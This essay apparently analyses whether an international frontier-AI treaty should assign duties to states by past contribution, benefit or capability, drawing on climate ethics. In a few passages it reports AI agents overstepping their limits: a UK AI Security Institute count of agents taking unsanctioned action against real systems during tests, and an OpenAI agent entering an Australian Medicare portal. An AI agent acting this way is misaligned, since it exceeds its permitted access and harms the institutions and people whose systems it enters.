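# Historical and Forward-Looking Bases for Assigning AI Treaty Duties

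## What would it mean to base AI treaty duties on history or on capability?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that developers in the United States and China build most of these systems, while the risks affect every country. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore have to divide duties among states in very different positions. Its drafters could assign duties based on which states created the risk or gained from it, or based on which states have the resources to act and which can build dangerous systems, now or in the near future.

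Imagine that two states have equally capable AI developers and economies of about the same size, but different histories. State A's companies and universities led the field for ten years, while State B caught up last year, with some help from research that A's scientists had published. An accident with one of B's systems would do as much damage as one with A's, which is a reason to give both states the same duties. But A has had ten years of revenue and influence from the technology, and for most of that time only its government could have slowed the work down. Anyone who thinks this affects what A owes accepts that history matters, and then has to say which duties it should affect.

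As of December 2026, no global treaty on frontier AI exists. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reported that Singapore's foreign minister was still proposing in September that states explore one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) identifies only one binding treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention, which consists of human-rights principles for parties to carry into domestic law.

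### Restraint, funding and repair

"Owing more" could mean several things, because a treaty could contain several kinds of duty.

A restraint duty obliges a state to limit or supervise AI development. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested one that every country could support, a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, at a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026. That ban would apply to all states in the same way. A cap on the size of training runs would also be a restraint duty, but in practice it would constrain only states with developers near the cap.

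A funding duty obliges a state to pay for safety work that everyone uses, or for other countries' access to the technology. At the same meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a shared system for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei called for systems that states could use to evaluate frontier models. Both would need funding for staff and computers. Access may matter more to many governments. Schwab and colleagues note that much AI policy in states without a frontier developer aims to secure a fair share of the benefits through computing power, skills and support for local languages.

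A repair duty obliges a state to remedy harm already done. For example, if an AI agent from State A broke into hospital systems in a third country, State A would compensate the hospitals. Such behaviour has precedents. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events across ten evaluation runs in which agents under test took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

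Climate ethics divides duties in a similar way. Mittiga's *Allocating the Burdens of Climate Action* (2019) separates mitigation (cutting emissions), adaptation (helping people adjust) and compensation for damage that neither can prevent. Restraint resembles mitigation and repair resembles compensation, but funding is a looser match for adaptation because much of the money would go on preventing harm. Mintz-Woo points out in *Compensation Duties* that the standard principles for sharing climate costs do not distinguish between these duties, so anyone who picks a principle still has to decide which duties it covers.

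If treaty duties depended only on history, A would have to restrain its developers more than B, and B's developers could go on building systems just as dangerous, which would make the restraint nearly useless. If they depended only on capability, B would unfairly owe as much compensation as A for damage from a system that A's developers released five years ago, merely because B has since learned to build something similar. The choice matters less for funding, because a dollar buys the same amount of incident reporting whoever pays it. A funding duty could rest on almost any basis and still serve its purpose, so the argument there is mostly about fairness.

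### Four bases for a duty

The climate debate supplies three of the candidates, and Mittiga's one-line versions carry over to AI with little change:

- **Contributor-pays** ("polluter pays" in environmental debates): those who caused a problem should bear its costs in proportion to their contribution.
- **Beneficiary-pays**: those who gained from the activity behind a problem should bear its costs to the extent that they gained, even if they did not cause it.
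- **Ability-to-pay**: those with the most resources should bear the most cost, whatever their part in the problem.

A **capability-based duty** falls on a state because of the AI systems its developers can build now (current capability) or that observers expect them to build (projected capability).

Duties based on a country's ability to pay can differ greatly from duties based on its AI capability. France and Canada are wealthy, and each has a company that trains general-purpose models, Mistral AI and Cohere. California's frontier AI law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, and Schwab and colleagues place both companies below it based on published estimates. France and Canada would owe a good deal under an ability-to-pay rule, but nothing yet under a duty triggered at that threshold. If the treaty used projected capability,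 their duties would depend on forecasts for Mistral and Cohere.

### Looking back and looking forward

Writers on climate ethics usually sort these principles into forward-looking and backward-looking ones. Ability-to-pay is forward-looking, Mintz-Woo explains, because it does not depend on historical fault or cause. It assigns costs to whoever is best placed to cover them from now on. Contributor-pays and beneficiary-pays are backward-looking because both assign costs based on past emissions, the first to the emitters and the second to those who benefited. Capability-based duties belong with ability-to-pay, because we can tell that State B is at the frontier without knowing how it got there.

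A and B are equally rich and equally capable, so they owe the same on either forward-looking basis. Under contributor-pays, A owes more, perhaps a great deal more.

Contributor-pays does not always depend on history. Principle 16 of the Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on the environment, endorses making polluters bear the cost of pollution. Mittiga reads it as "present-oriented", meaning that governments charge firms for their current emissions, not past ones. The AI equivalent would be a fee on each large training run, set higher for riskier runs. A and B would pay the same fee for the same run. Such a fee also differs from a capability-based duty, since a state that could train a dangerous system but chose not to would pay nothing. The dispute about pioneer states, whose companies, universities or public money led the early development of frontier AI, concerns the backward-looking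 version of contributor-pays.

Beneficiary-pays can be historical or forward-looking, because an activity and the gains from it can occur at different times. Mittiga's definition covers benefits from activities that "cause(d)" climate change, so the activities can be past or present. Mittiga also cites the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that people in rich industrial states still benefit from their countries' early industry and that later generations probably will too. With AI, drafters could add up what A's economy has earned from frontier systems so far, a historical basis that would fall mainly on A. Or they could charge each state a share of its gains from AI every year from now on. B would pay under that scheme, and so would a country that never trained a model but uses other countries' models very well.

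### The climate formula

Negotiators faced this choice in 1992, when governments had to explain why rich countries should do more for the environment than poor ones. They settled on "common but differentiated responsibilities" (CBDR), which means that all states share a duty but owe different amounts. Under Principle 7 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), developed countries accept a responsibility partly because of "the pressures their societies place on the global environment" and partly because of the technology and money they have. Article 3(1) of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), from the same year, uses the longer phrase "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" and concludes that developed countries "should take the lead" (UNFCCC, *Full Text of the Convention*).

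Both texts join contribution and capability only with an "and". They do not rank the two, and they provide no rule for cases where the two reasons point to different states. Principle 7 might hint at a ranking, because the sentence that introduces CBDR mentions only states' different contributions to environmental damage, and resources appear in the next sentence. But that next sentence refers to the pressures societies "place" on the environment, in the present tense, so even the part about contribution need not be about history.

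The gap was deliberate. Barral's *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Justice* calls the text an extremely fragile compromise. Developing countries wanted past contributions to create legal liability. Developed countries said they owed a larger share because they had greater means, and argued that they could not be held liable for conduct that was legal at the time. The United States attached a statement to the declaration that accepted a "special leadership role" because of its wealth and expertise but rejected any reading that implied liability. In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, published by the United Nations, the International Court of Justice still found that CBDR covers both historical and current contributions and current capabilities. Wassim Dbouk argues in ReliefWeb's *Whose Responsibility?* that the court gave present means more practical weight.

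The climate negotiators could leave this open because the two reasons led to mostly the same countries. The court describes a range with the most developed states at one end, which have large past emissions and the means to cut emissions, and the least developed at the other, which have little of either. A and B don't fit this range because they differ in their past and in hardly anything else. A treaty that borrowed the climate phrase would therefore leave them to argue over exactly the point the phrase was designed to avoid. It would also cause confusion, because "capabilities" in climate law are a state's means of acting, such as money and technology, which are closer to ability-to-pay than to what a state's AI developers can build.

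### From companies to states

Counting A's past against it on any basis requires explaining whose past that is. Treaties bind states, but companies build most frontier systems. The total of what A's companies have trained is A's contribution only if there is some reason to hold A's government accountable for it.

International environmental law connects a state's duties to the conduct of private firms. Under Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration, states must ensure that activities within their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment of other states. In the opinion published by the United Nations, the court said that a government must regulate private firms and enforce those regulations. The state is responsible for its own failure to do so, but the firms' conduct is not attributed to it. The court named fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences among the things that may put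 a state in breach. The standard is due diligence, so a state that took every measure within its power is not at fault merely because harm occurred. A similar rule exists outside environmental law. According to a commentary on state responsibility reproduced in the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human-rights institute, a state may be responsible for the effects of private conduct if it failed to take the measures needed to prevent them.

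In AI, a state's contribution is what it funded, what it permitted and what it failed to regulate. For A, that might mean research grants and cheap power for data centres, approval for ever larger training runs, and ten years without a law on safety testing. Two states with identical companies could therefore have quite different records. This view of contribution also explains why the host state is held responsible. Governments elsewhere face models from companies that they cannot license or tax, as Schwab and colleagues put it. For most of the decade, A therefore had a means of controlling these companies that other states lacked.

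On this account, history and capability are hard to separate. Due diligence varies with a state's means, and the court accepted that a state without the resources to obtain and act on scientific information may not be at fault for failing to prevent harm. How much A contributed by leaving its companies unregulated therefore depends partly on what A was able to do at the time. The court also held that a state can be in breach without any damage, but owes reparation only where there is a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. A's ten years of lax regulation could therefore count heavily against it without obliging it to compensate anyone.

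A may also have had no duty to regulate AI in the first place. The court was dealing with the climate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on states' obligations to regulate AI, treats it as unsettled whether the precautionary principle requires states to act against the threat from AI or merely justifies and guides what they choose to do. An older and broader rule, from the court's 1949 Corfu Channel judgment, forbids a state to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against other states' rights, so applying it to A would depend on what A knew. If A broke no rule that existed at the time, the case for charging it more must rest on moral grounds until a treaty gives it legal force.

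## Do the states that pioneered frontier AI owe more because they created the risk?

If the case against State A has to be moral, most of it can come from climate ethics, where philosophers have argued for decades about why countries that industrialised early should pay more for a problem that now affects everyone. Parts of their argument work better for AI than for carbon dioxide, but one important part hardly works for AI.

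### The argument about emissions

Shue, in *Global environment and international inequality*, starts from the everyday rule that people should clean up their own messes. The rule gives people a reason not to make messes that cost more than they are worth. It is also fair, because someone who keeps the benefit and leaves the cost to others has become better off at their expense. Shue's first principle of equity applies this to states, in four steps:

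1. A party imposed costs on others.
2. The others did not consent.
3. The party gained an unfair advantage by doing so.
4. Those left worse off may therefore demand that the party carry extra burdens in future, at least large enough to cancel the advantage.

Early industrialisation fits, in Shue's view, because rich countries took most of the benefits while everyone bears the damage to the atmosphere.

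Neumayer's *In Defence of Historical Accountability for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2000) turns the same idea into a sum. Neumayer gives three reasons for counting the past. Warming depends on gas that has built up over many years, so no single year's emissions explain it. Polluters should pay for the damage they cause. And nobody owns the atmosphere's capacity to absorb gas, so every person has an equal claim to it, wherever and whenever they live. A country that has used more than its people's share is in debt to countries that have used less. For each past year:

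debt = the country's emissions still in the air − (its share of world population × world emissions still in the air)

A country's total debt is the sum of its debts for each year that a treaty counts. If 100 units from one year are still in the air, and a country with 5% of the world's people emitted 20 of them, it owes 15 for that year. The debts of all countries add up to zero. Old emissions slowly leave the atmosphere, so a debt shrinks even without repayment. Neumayer notes that debtors would therefore want a long repayment period, with most of the repayment due near the end.

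Caney (2005), in *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change*, agrees that polluters should pay for much of their recent pollution but thinks the principle leaves many cases uncovered. Many polluters are dead, others could not have known they were doing harm, some are too poor to pay, and some will refuse. The principle also doesn't specify how much anyone may emit before owing something, so it needs a separate theory of fair shares.

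One of Caney's examples closely resembles States A and B. Two countries have the same standard of living today, but one emitted far too much in the past. If its citizens have to pay more now, they end up with less than people in the other country because of what earlier inhabitants did. Caney compares this to giving a boy a worse education because one of his ancestors went to Eton.

### The same argument about AI

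By this argument, A should carry more of the burden than B for three reasons. A's developers, with their government's help or permission, exposed people in other countries to harm or risk without those people's agreement. A gained an advantage. And A either could have known what it was doing or owes something even if it could not.

The point about consent seems right. People all over the world choose to use AI products, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not agreed to a higher chance of an engineered pandemic, and neither have people who never use the products.

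Caney's Eton objection mostly does not apply to frontier AI. Large emissions go back two centuries, while the work behind today's frontier systems goes back about fifteen years, and most of the governments, companies and researchers involved are still around. Climate philosophers often answer the problem of dead polluters by holding states and firms responsible, since these outlive their members. According to Mintz-Woo, critics reply that responsibility must ultimately rest on individuals. That reply has much less force for AI, because most of the individuals are still alive.

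The objection still has a little force. Mittiga points out that many people alive today were children in 1990, when climate science had become widely known. Likewise, a 25-year-old taxpayer in State A was 15 when its lead began, and some older taxpayers opposed its AI development. Changes in company ownership also complicate the record, much as changing borders complicate emissions records. DeepMind began in London in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, so a treaty would need a rule for dividing its work between Britain and the United States. These seem like ordinary accounting problems. Neumayer suggests settling the climate versions with proxies such as population or economic output, and drafters could do something similar for a merger.

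The poverty objection does not help the pioneers either, since they are rich.

The fair-shares argument does not apply to AI training. Neumayer's calculation needs a limited common resource that early users took too much of. Blomfield (2016), in *Historical Use of the Climate Sink*, observes that claims about emission debts often rest on such a principle of fair shares in natural resources. AI training has no equivalent resource. When A trained a model in 2020, it did not use up any of B's opportunity to train one in 2026. Even if a treaty capped the world's training compute each year, A's runs from earlier years would not have used any of this year's allowance. A therefore exceeded no quota, and nobody can calculate its debt by subtracting a fair share from its total.

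Shue's version requires only that A gained unfairly by imposing burdens on others. Caney objects that calling the gain unfair assumes some view of what each party was entitled to. That is true, but the argument need only assume that nobody is entitled to endanger foreigners for profit without their agreement. It is difficult to say what burdens A imposed and how much of them remains.

### What remains of the pioneers' contribution

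A pioneering state may have contributed to today's risk by doing research, training models, releasing them and putting pressure on others to race. The effects of these activities last for very different lengths of time.

Research lasts longest because nobody can take back published knowledge, whereas even carbon dioxide eventually leaves the air. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a large neural network could beat older methods at recognising images, and in 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. But research is an awkward basis for treaty duties. Publication gave the same knowledge to everyone, including people who work on making AI safe, and a treaty that assigned duties for publishing would reward secrecy. It would also count Canada as a pioneer with substantial duties, although Canada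 has no frontier developer.

Training runs are the easiest contribution to count and probably the least durable. A model cannot hurt anyone once its developer has withdrawn and deleted it. However, the developer keeps what it learned and earned, and some of the model's output may end up in the training data of later models. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) identifies this as one way that faults spread from one system to another. Training compute, though a convenient measure of what A did, is therefore a poor guide to how much danger A's past work still causes.

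Once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download, no one can recall the copies. Newer models soon outperform it, but a model that could help someone attack a hospital in 2024 can still do so today unless the hospital has improved its defences. Tran adds that errors in a base model pass into the many products that other companies build on it, where they are hard to trace. These releases are the closest match in AI to carbon dioxide emissions, and latecomers can make them as easily as pioneers.

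Race pressure is the hardest to measure. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes a model and details of how it was made. Other companies catch up with the leaders, who respond by rushing out products with less care. A's early success may have started such a race. Once several states are in it, though, each of them keeps it going, so B would also have to answer for its part. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* describes how the Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba intensified a competition that American companies had begun.

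A's duty depends heavily on how quickly contributions to the risk fade. Suppose A's developers did one training run a year for ten years, all equally risky, and B's developers did their first in the same year as A's tenth. If nothing fades, A has contributed ten times as much as B. If the danger from each run halves every year, A's ten runs add up to about 2 units (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), compared with 1 for B. Neumayer's formula adjusts in a similar way, by counting only gas that is still in the air. Methane, which he says stays there for about ten years, creates a much shorter-lived debt than carbon dioxide does.

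Neumayer also answered critics who thought history hardly mattered because the big emitters of the past were still the big emitters. By one estimate he cites, developed countries accounted for 85.9% of the rise in carbon dioxide since 1800 and 73.6% of emissions in 1987. He replied that the two figures would diverge as poorer countries emitted more. With AI, the fast fading of past contributions would keep the historical and current shares close together, however many latecomers arrived. A's extra debt would then consist mainly of research, released models and whatever the race has added, which nobody knows how to measure.

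### Does a risk create a debt before any harm?

Shue's argument is about costs that people already bear. Most of the catastrophic harm that people fear from AI has not happened, so the first step of the argument applies to AI only if AI has already imposed some other cost.

Suppose a man keeps explosives in his garage for ten years, then has them taken away before any go off. His neighbours have good reason to be angry, but it is hard to say how much he owes them for an explosion that never happened. If they spent money on thicker walls, he should probably pay for the walls. If the explosives were still there, he should get rid of them, but he would have to do that even if he had brought them home yesterday.

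AI risks divide in the same way. A model that A's developers retired without incident leaves nothing to repair. But if other governments had to strengthen their computer systems because of that model, they can ask A to share the cost. If A's developers still run a dangerous system, A ought to make it safe, regardless of how old its programme is.

Some law does attach duties to danger alone. *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* cites an annex to the Antarctic environmental treaty whose definition of an emergency includes an accident that "imminently threatens" significant harm. Other treaties let people recover what they spend on limiting the damage after an accident. But both rules depend on a particular event, and neither comes close to making a state pay for ten years of general risk.

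Weil offers a better reason to charge for risk in advance, which is that nobody could collect afterwards. If humanity went extinct, no one would be left to sue. Even an accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the company responsible and exhaust its insurance, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the company no additional reason to prevent one that killed ten million. Weil proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages that reflect the larger danger.

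This depends on how common near misses are. Suppose a company and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion for any one incident, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, charging $10 billion each time covers the $10 trillion. If there are only ten, the charges come to $100 billion, or 1% of the cost, and developers still have little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Weil accepts that in the second case governments might need to approve models before release.

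The argument applies to states too, because no government could compensate the rest of the world for a catastrophe. Treaty members would have to collect any compensation beforehand, for example through a fee on training runs. But that fee would depend on current risk, so A would owe extra only for past actions that still add to the danger.

### Liability with and without fault

Once harm has occurred, the liability rule determines whether the party that caused it must pay. Under a fault-based rule, that party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful.

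Weil argues that fault is the wrong test for frontier AI. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the danger or the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a developer that had run all the usual tests would probably escape liability for a scam run with its model, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were likely to fail. The court would never consider whether the developer should have built a system that nobody fully understands. American law already applies strict liability to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI the same way.

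Governments have resisted such a rule for themselves. *Purposes of, and Approaches to, International Liability* explains that if states had to pay for damage from lawful activities, they could be strictly liable for any hazardous business on their territory. Many states opposed this, so negotiators turned to making operators pay, backed by compulsory insurance and compensation funds. Tran describes an early domestic example, the 1957 Price-Anderson Act in the United States, which made nuclear reactor operators strictly liable, required them to buy private insurance, and had the federal government cover further losses.

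Tran says public backing for AI companies is harder to defend because the public would cover the losses while the companies kept the profits. Few scholars support full state backing except where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. That exception might well apply to a pioneer. If A subsidised its companies' data centres and used their models in its army, it has a weaker case than most governments for leaving the companies to cover the losses.

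Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove that a pioneer state was careless, but would still have to show that it caused the harm. Caney distinguishes two versions of the "polluter pays" principle. The first connects one act to one harm, while the second makes several polluters who jointly caused a harm pay in proportion to what each added. Climate change needs the second because no one can match a particular bit of warming to a particular factory. With AI, investigators can often trace a harm to a particular act and use the first.

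For example, in June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI informed the responsible agency on 10 September, nearly three months later, and said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response. OpenAI then apologised and announced an Australian task force to help prevent further attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). In November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review. They include considering mandatory reports of AI safety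 incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026).

OpenAI owed the apology because the agent was its own. Australia would have had the same complaint if the agent had belonged to a company in a country that reached the frontier only last year. The US government could share responsibility because it was able to regulate OpenAI in June 2026, but that would be true whichever country led the field in 2020. The known damage was limited, so the case is a weak guide to what states would demand after a disaster, though it is hard to see why a larger accident would change who had caused it.

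In some cases, a pioneer's earlier work could be part of the cause of a harm. Tran imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model and gives patients false information. The local company is fairly clearly responsible, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is too. If a fault in the original model produced the bad advice, there is a case for making its developer pay part of the damages. Weil doubts that liability could extend much further. If one company's release leads a rival to rush and the rival's system then does harm, suing the first company would not be plausible, even though its release made the harm more likely. So liability will not cover most of the risk that a pioneer added through its research and by pressuring others to race. To make a pioneer pay for that risk, the treaty would have to set a contribution in advance.

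### When did ignorance stop being an excuse?

A could reply that its scientists and officials did not know in the early years that they were creating a danger. Climate ethicists call this defence excusable ignorance, and it applies to people who did not know about the harm and could not reasonably have known.

Shue answers that excusing past emitters because they were ignorant confuses punishment with responsibility. He agrees that it would be unfair to punish a factory owner of 1850 for warming the planet, for instance by demanding double damages. But someone who breaks something by accident and expects another person to clean it up is treating that person as a servant. Neumayer adds that in most legal systems ignorance does not cancel liability for damage. Caney replies that if punishing the ignorant is wrong, it is unclear why sending them a large bill is acceptable. He thinks Shue and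 Neumayer consider only what the victims need and overlook what is fair to those who must pay. Even Weil's strict liability covers only foreseeable harms, so adopting that rule would still require deciding what could have been foreseen.

A common compromise is to pick a date after which nobody can plead ignorance. For climate change, Neumayer chooses the mid-1980s, and the philosopher Peter Singer chooses 1990, when the UN's climate science panel published its first report. Butt (2016), in *Historical Emissions*, notes that others have proposed dates as early as 1840 and 1896, the year the chemist Svante Arrhenius published his paper on carbonic acid in the air and the temperature of the ground.

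Warnings about AI also go back a long way:

- 1951: Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, says in a lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage.
- 1965: the statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, writes that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. It would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.
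- 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book about these dangers, and Stephen Hawking warns that full AI could end the human race.
- 2022: over a third of the AI researchers in a survey agree that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.
- March 2023: an open letter with support from industry leaders calls for a six-month pause in developing more powerful systems. No pause follows.
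- May 2023: the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sign a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- September 2023: Britain's deputy prime minister repeats that message at the UN General Assembly.
- November 2023: 28 countries and the European Union, with both the United States and China among them, sign the Bletchley Declaration. It recognises that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

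*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* documents most of the warnings from 2014 to September 2023.

Turing and Good wrote too early for their warnings to count as notice of the risk. Arrhenius was writing about a gas that factories were already releasing, while Turing and Good were writing about machines that nobody knew how to build. A minister who read Good's article in 1965 would not have known which research to stop. By 2014 the warnings were prominent enough that anyone leading an AI company should have known about them, although it was still unclear whether neural networks would lead to the machines that Bostrom described. The latest possible date for the companies is May 2023, when their leaders signed the warning. For governments it is November 2023, because states that signed the Bletchley Declaration cannot later claim that they had not been warned.

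There is a case for an earlier date. Butt reports Alexa Zellentin's view that it is enough if people had some sign that they were starting something they could not fully control, with effects they could not foresee. Developers of neural networks could have said that about their own work well before 2023. Caney mentions a related argument that emitters should have been cautious once there was reason to suspect harm, even without proof. The strength of that argument depends on when a duty of precaution begins, which is still disputed for AI.

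If drafters choose November 2023, the defence excuses A's early research but not its three most recent years, which contain most of its computation because training runs have grown so quickly. B has no excuse, because it built its first frontier systems last year, after every warning on the list and perhaps after its own government had signed the declaration. Each of B's training runs is therefore harder to excuse than A's early ones.

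Caney would assign the excused part of the burden to the most advantaged, whatever their history. In *Climate Change, Historical Emissions, and Unjust Benefits*, Duus-Otterstrom (2024) argues that even emissions from before 1990 may matter because people today still benefit from them. Neither approach would base that burden on who caused the problem.

Butt also challenges the defence, arguing that ignorance excuses people only if knowledge would have changed what they did. If we are convinced that they would have carried on regardless, their successors can still owe the costs. The standard of proof is close to the "beyond reasonable doubt" of a criminal trial. For climate, the usual evidence is that emissions kept rising after 1990, but Mintz-Woo reports the rejoinder that later behaviour is only a clue to what people would have done earlier.

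This evidence is stronger for AI, because the people who received the warnings in 2023 were often the same people who had built the earlier systems, and they kept building. It doesn't prove that they would have kept building in 2015 if they had been certain of the danger. In 2023 each company could see rivals close behind, which was less true in 2015, so slowing down might have been easier then.

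### "Others would have built it anyway"

A's other defence is that if its companies had held back, another country's would have developed the technology, and the world would face the same risk today.

A simple case shows why this excuse fails. Two factories each dump 12 tonnes of waste into a lake where anything over 10 tonnes kills the fish. The fish die, and restocking the lake costs $100,000. The first factory's owner points out, correctly, that the fish would have died even without its waste, and the second's owner can say the same. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, because each of several causes was sufficient to produce it. If the excuse works for one owner, it works for both, and the fishermen have to pay, which nearly everyone finds absurd. Under Caney's rule for joint causes, each owner would pay $50,000, because each factory supplied half of the waste.

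AI differs from the lake in one respect, because A built its systems first and the others would have built theirs later. A is more like a thief who takes a wallet that a second thief was about to steal. The first thief still has to give the money back. The theft may seem to matter less because the victim would have lost the wallet anyway, but the second thief took nothing and so does not owe the money.

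Timing also matters. If B would have reached the frontier five years later without A, then A brought the danger forward by five years. Researchers could have used that time to work on safety, and governments could have used it to write laws. Someone who counts only the difference A made should still hold A responsible for the loss of those five years, which is less than responsibility for the whole risk but could be a large share of it.

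B's progress also depended partly on A's. B's developers read A's papers and could see from A's products that the approach worked. A's lead may be why B's government decided to spend money on AI. To show that others would have built the same systems anyway, A would need evidence of what they would have done without its influence, and there is very little. The defence is more convincing for basic research, where several groups in different countries were often working on similar ideas, than for the enormous training runs that only a few companies could afford.

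Inevitability could show that A could not have prevented the outcome alone. That is a fair answer to anyone who blames A for failing to save the world by stopping, but not to a request that A help pay for what it did, just as the factory owes its $50,000 even though it could not have saved the fish. The defence also works only for individual states. The few states with frontier developers could have slowed down together, and none of them can excuse the whole group by pointing to the others.

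A would also weaken its case by using both defences at once. To plead ignorance successfully against Butt, A has to maintain that it might have acted differently if it had known the danger. But if A also says that stopping would have been pointless because its rivals would have gone ahead, that gives us reason to think it would have carried on even if it had known.

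## Should the states that gain from AI pay, whoever built it?

State A defends its conduct by saying that it did not know the danger and that others would have built the technology anyway. Neither defence changes the fact that A has gained from AI, which is the reason to pay under the beneficiary-pays principle. The principle also covers states that have only used other countries' models and so have no conduct to defend.

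Philosophers disagree about why a gain would create a duty. Some think the gain must come from a wrong that one party did to another. Others think free-riding is enough, meaning that one party enjoys a benefit while others bear its burdens. Drafters of a treaty based on wrongdoing would have to look for particular victims, while a treaty based on free-riding could place duties on almost every country with an internet connection.

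### Gains from a wrong

In *Who Bears the Climate Burden?*, Richard (2026) illustrates the wrongdoing account with a job interview. Vic is the best candidate, but Peter wants Ben to get the job, so he sabotages Vic's car and then disappears. Ben is innocent, but many people still feel that he owes something to Vic rather than to someone who missed an interview because of snow.

Butt defended this idea in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007), arguing that if we condemn what Peter did, we cannot refuse to undo its effects merely because they favour us. Barry and Kirby quote this argument in *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays* (2017) and add others. Robert Goodin compares such gains to goods with a tainted title, which an innocent holder still has to give up. Barry and David Wiens argue that keeping the gain prolongs the harm, because it stands in the way of putting things right for the victim.

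Richard quotes a formal version by the philosopher Robert Huseby. Suppose someone else's action benefits Ben and harms Vic. Ben then owes Vic compensation, up to the amount he gained, unless another person has a stronger duty to pay her, as Peter would if he came back.

The argument is much weaker when no wrong was done. If weeks of rain help a shop that sells tropical plants and hurt the solar energy business next door, in Richard's view the plant seller owes the solar business no compensation, even though the same weather caused the gain and the loss. Much of the economic harm from AI looks like this. If a translation tool makes exporters in one country richer and puts translators in another out of work, the gain and the loss have the same cause, as they do whenever a cheaper product arrives. To use the wrongdoing account, drafters have to identify a wrong that goes beyond ordinary competition.

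The wrong usually alleged is that developers trained their models on books, news articles, photographs and forum posts, mostly without asking the people who made them. An opinion article on the website Bot Populi describes broad agreement that AI companies took enormous value from this shared material and gave little back. It is less clear whether they broke the law. In 2025 a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's use of books for training was fair use but that its library of pirated copies was not, and the company agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion. Under that ruling the wrong was the piracy, which is much narrower than training itself.

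In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, Sahebi and Formosa (2025) point to other possible wrongs in poorer countries, including environmental damage from mining for AI hardware, and low pay and trauma among some people who work on AI systems. They accept that concerns about extracting resources apply to other industries too.

Even where the wrong is clear, this account is of little use to a treaty on frontier AI. The developers who took the data still exist and can pay, so under Huseby's rule they must pay before any state or customer that gained innocently. The money would also have to go to the people who were wronged. Barry and Kirby imagine a law firm whose senior members make it hard for women to win promotion. The men who gained owe something to those women in particular, not to anyone who has had bad luck. If taking a novelist's books was wrong, the developer likewise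 owes the novelist, and a treaty body could not spend that money on a system for reporting AI incidents. The wrongdoing account therefore supports repair duties far better than funding duties.

If A's developers wronged people abroad by exposing them to danger without their consent, then everyone who gains from frontier AI gains from that wrong, and most of the world's population are its victims. A would dispute this, especially for the years when it could claim it didn't know of the danger.

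### Gains that leave others with the cost

A treaty could avoid that dispute by basing duties on free-riding instead. Gosseries's *Emissions historiques et free-riding* starts from the philosopher David Gauthier's distinction between free-riders and parasites. Shipowners who steer by a lighthouse without helping to pay for it are free-riders. A factory owner who pollutes the air without compensating the neighbours is a parasite, because he pushes part of the cost of his activity onto them. Gosseries says you free-ride when another person's action benefits you and others carry more than their proportionate share of the costs that go with the benefit.

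Gosseries applies this to three islands. The Americans, on one island, make goods in dirty factories. The Europeans, on another, buy the goods but emit nothing themselves. The resulting climate change harms Bangladesh, the third island, which trades with neither. On his account, the Americans are parasites on Bangladesh and the Europeans are free-riders on it. The Europeans have paid the Americans a fair price, but nobody has compensated Bangladesh. He then imagines that a tidal wave destroys the American island. The Europeans are still free-riders, so they can owe compensation even after the polluter has gone.

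AI fits this pattern well. State A's companies build the models and customers in State C pay the full subscription price, while State D has few users but faces the same risk of an engineered pandemic. C cannot argue that it has already paid for its AI, because the price covers chips, electricity and engineers but not the danger to D.

In 2012, Edward Page defended a related view about the climate, based on what he calls unjust enrichment. Barry and Kirby explain that the standard example in common law is a mistaken payment. If a bank puts someone else's money in your account, you have done nothing wrong, but you have to give it back.

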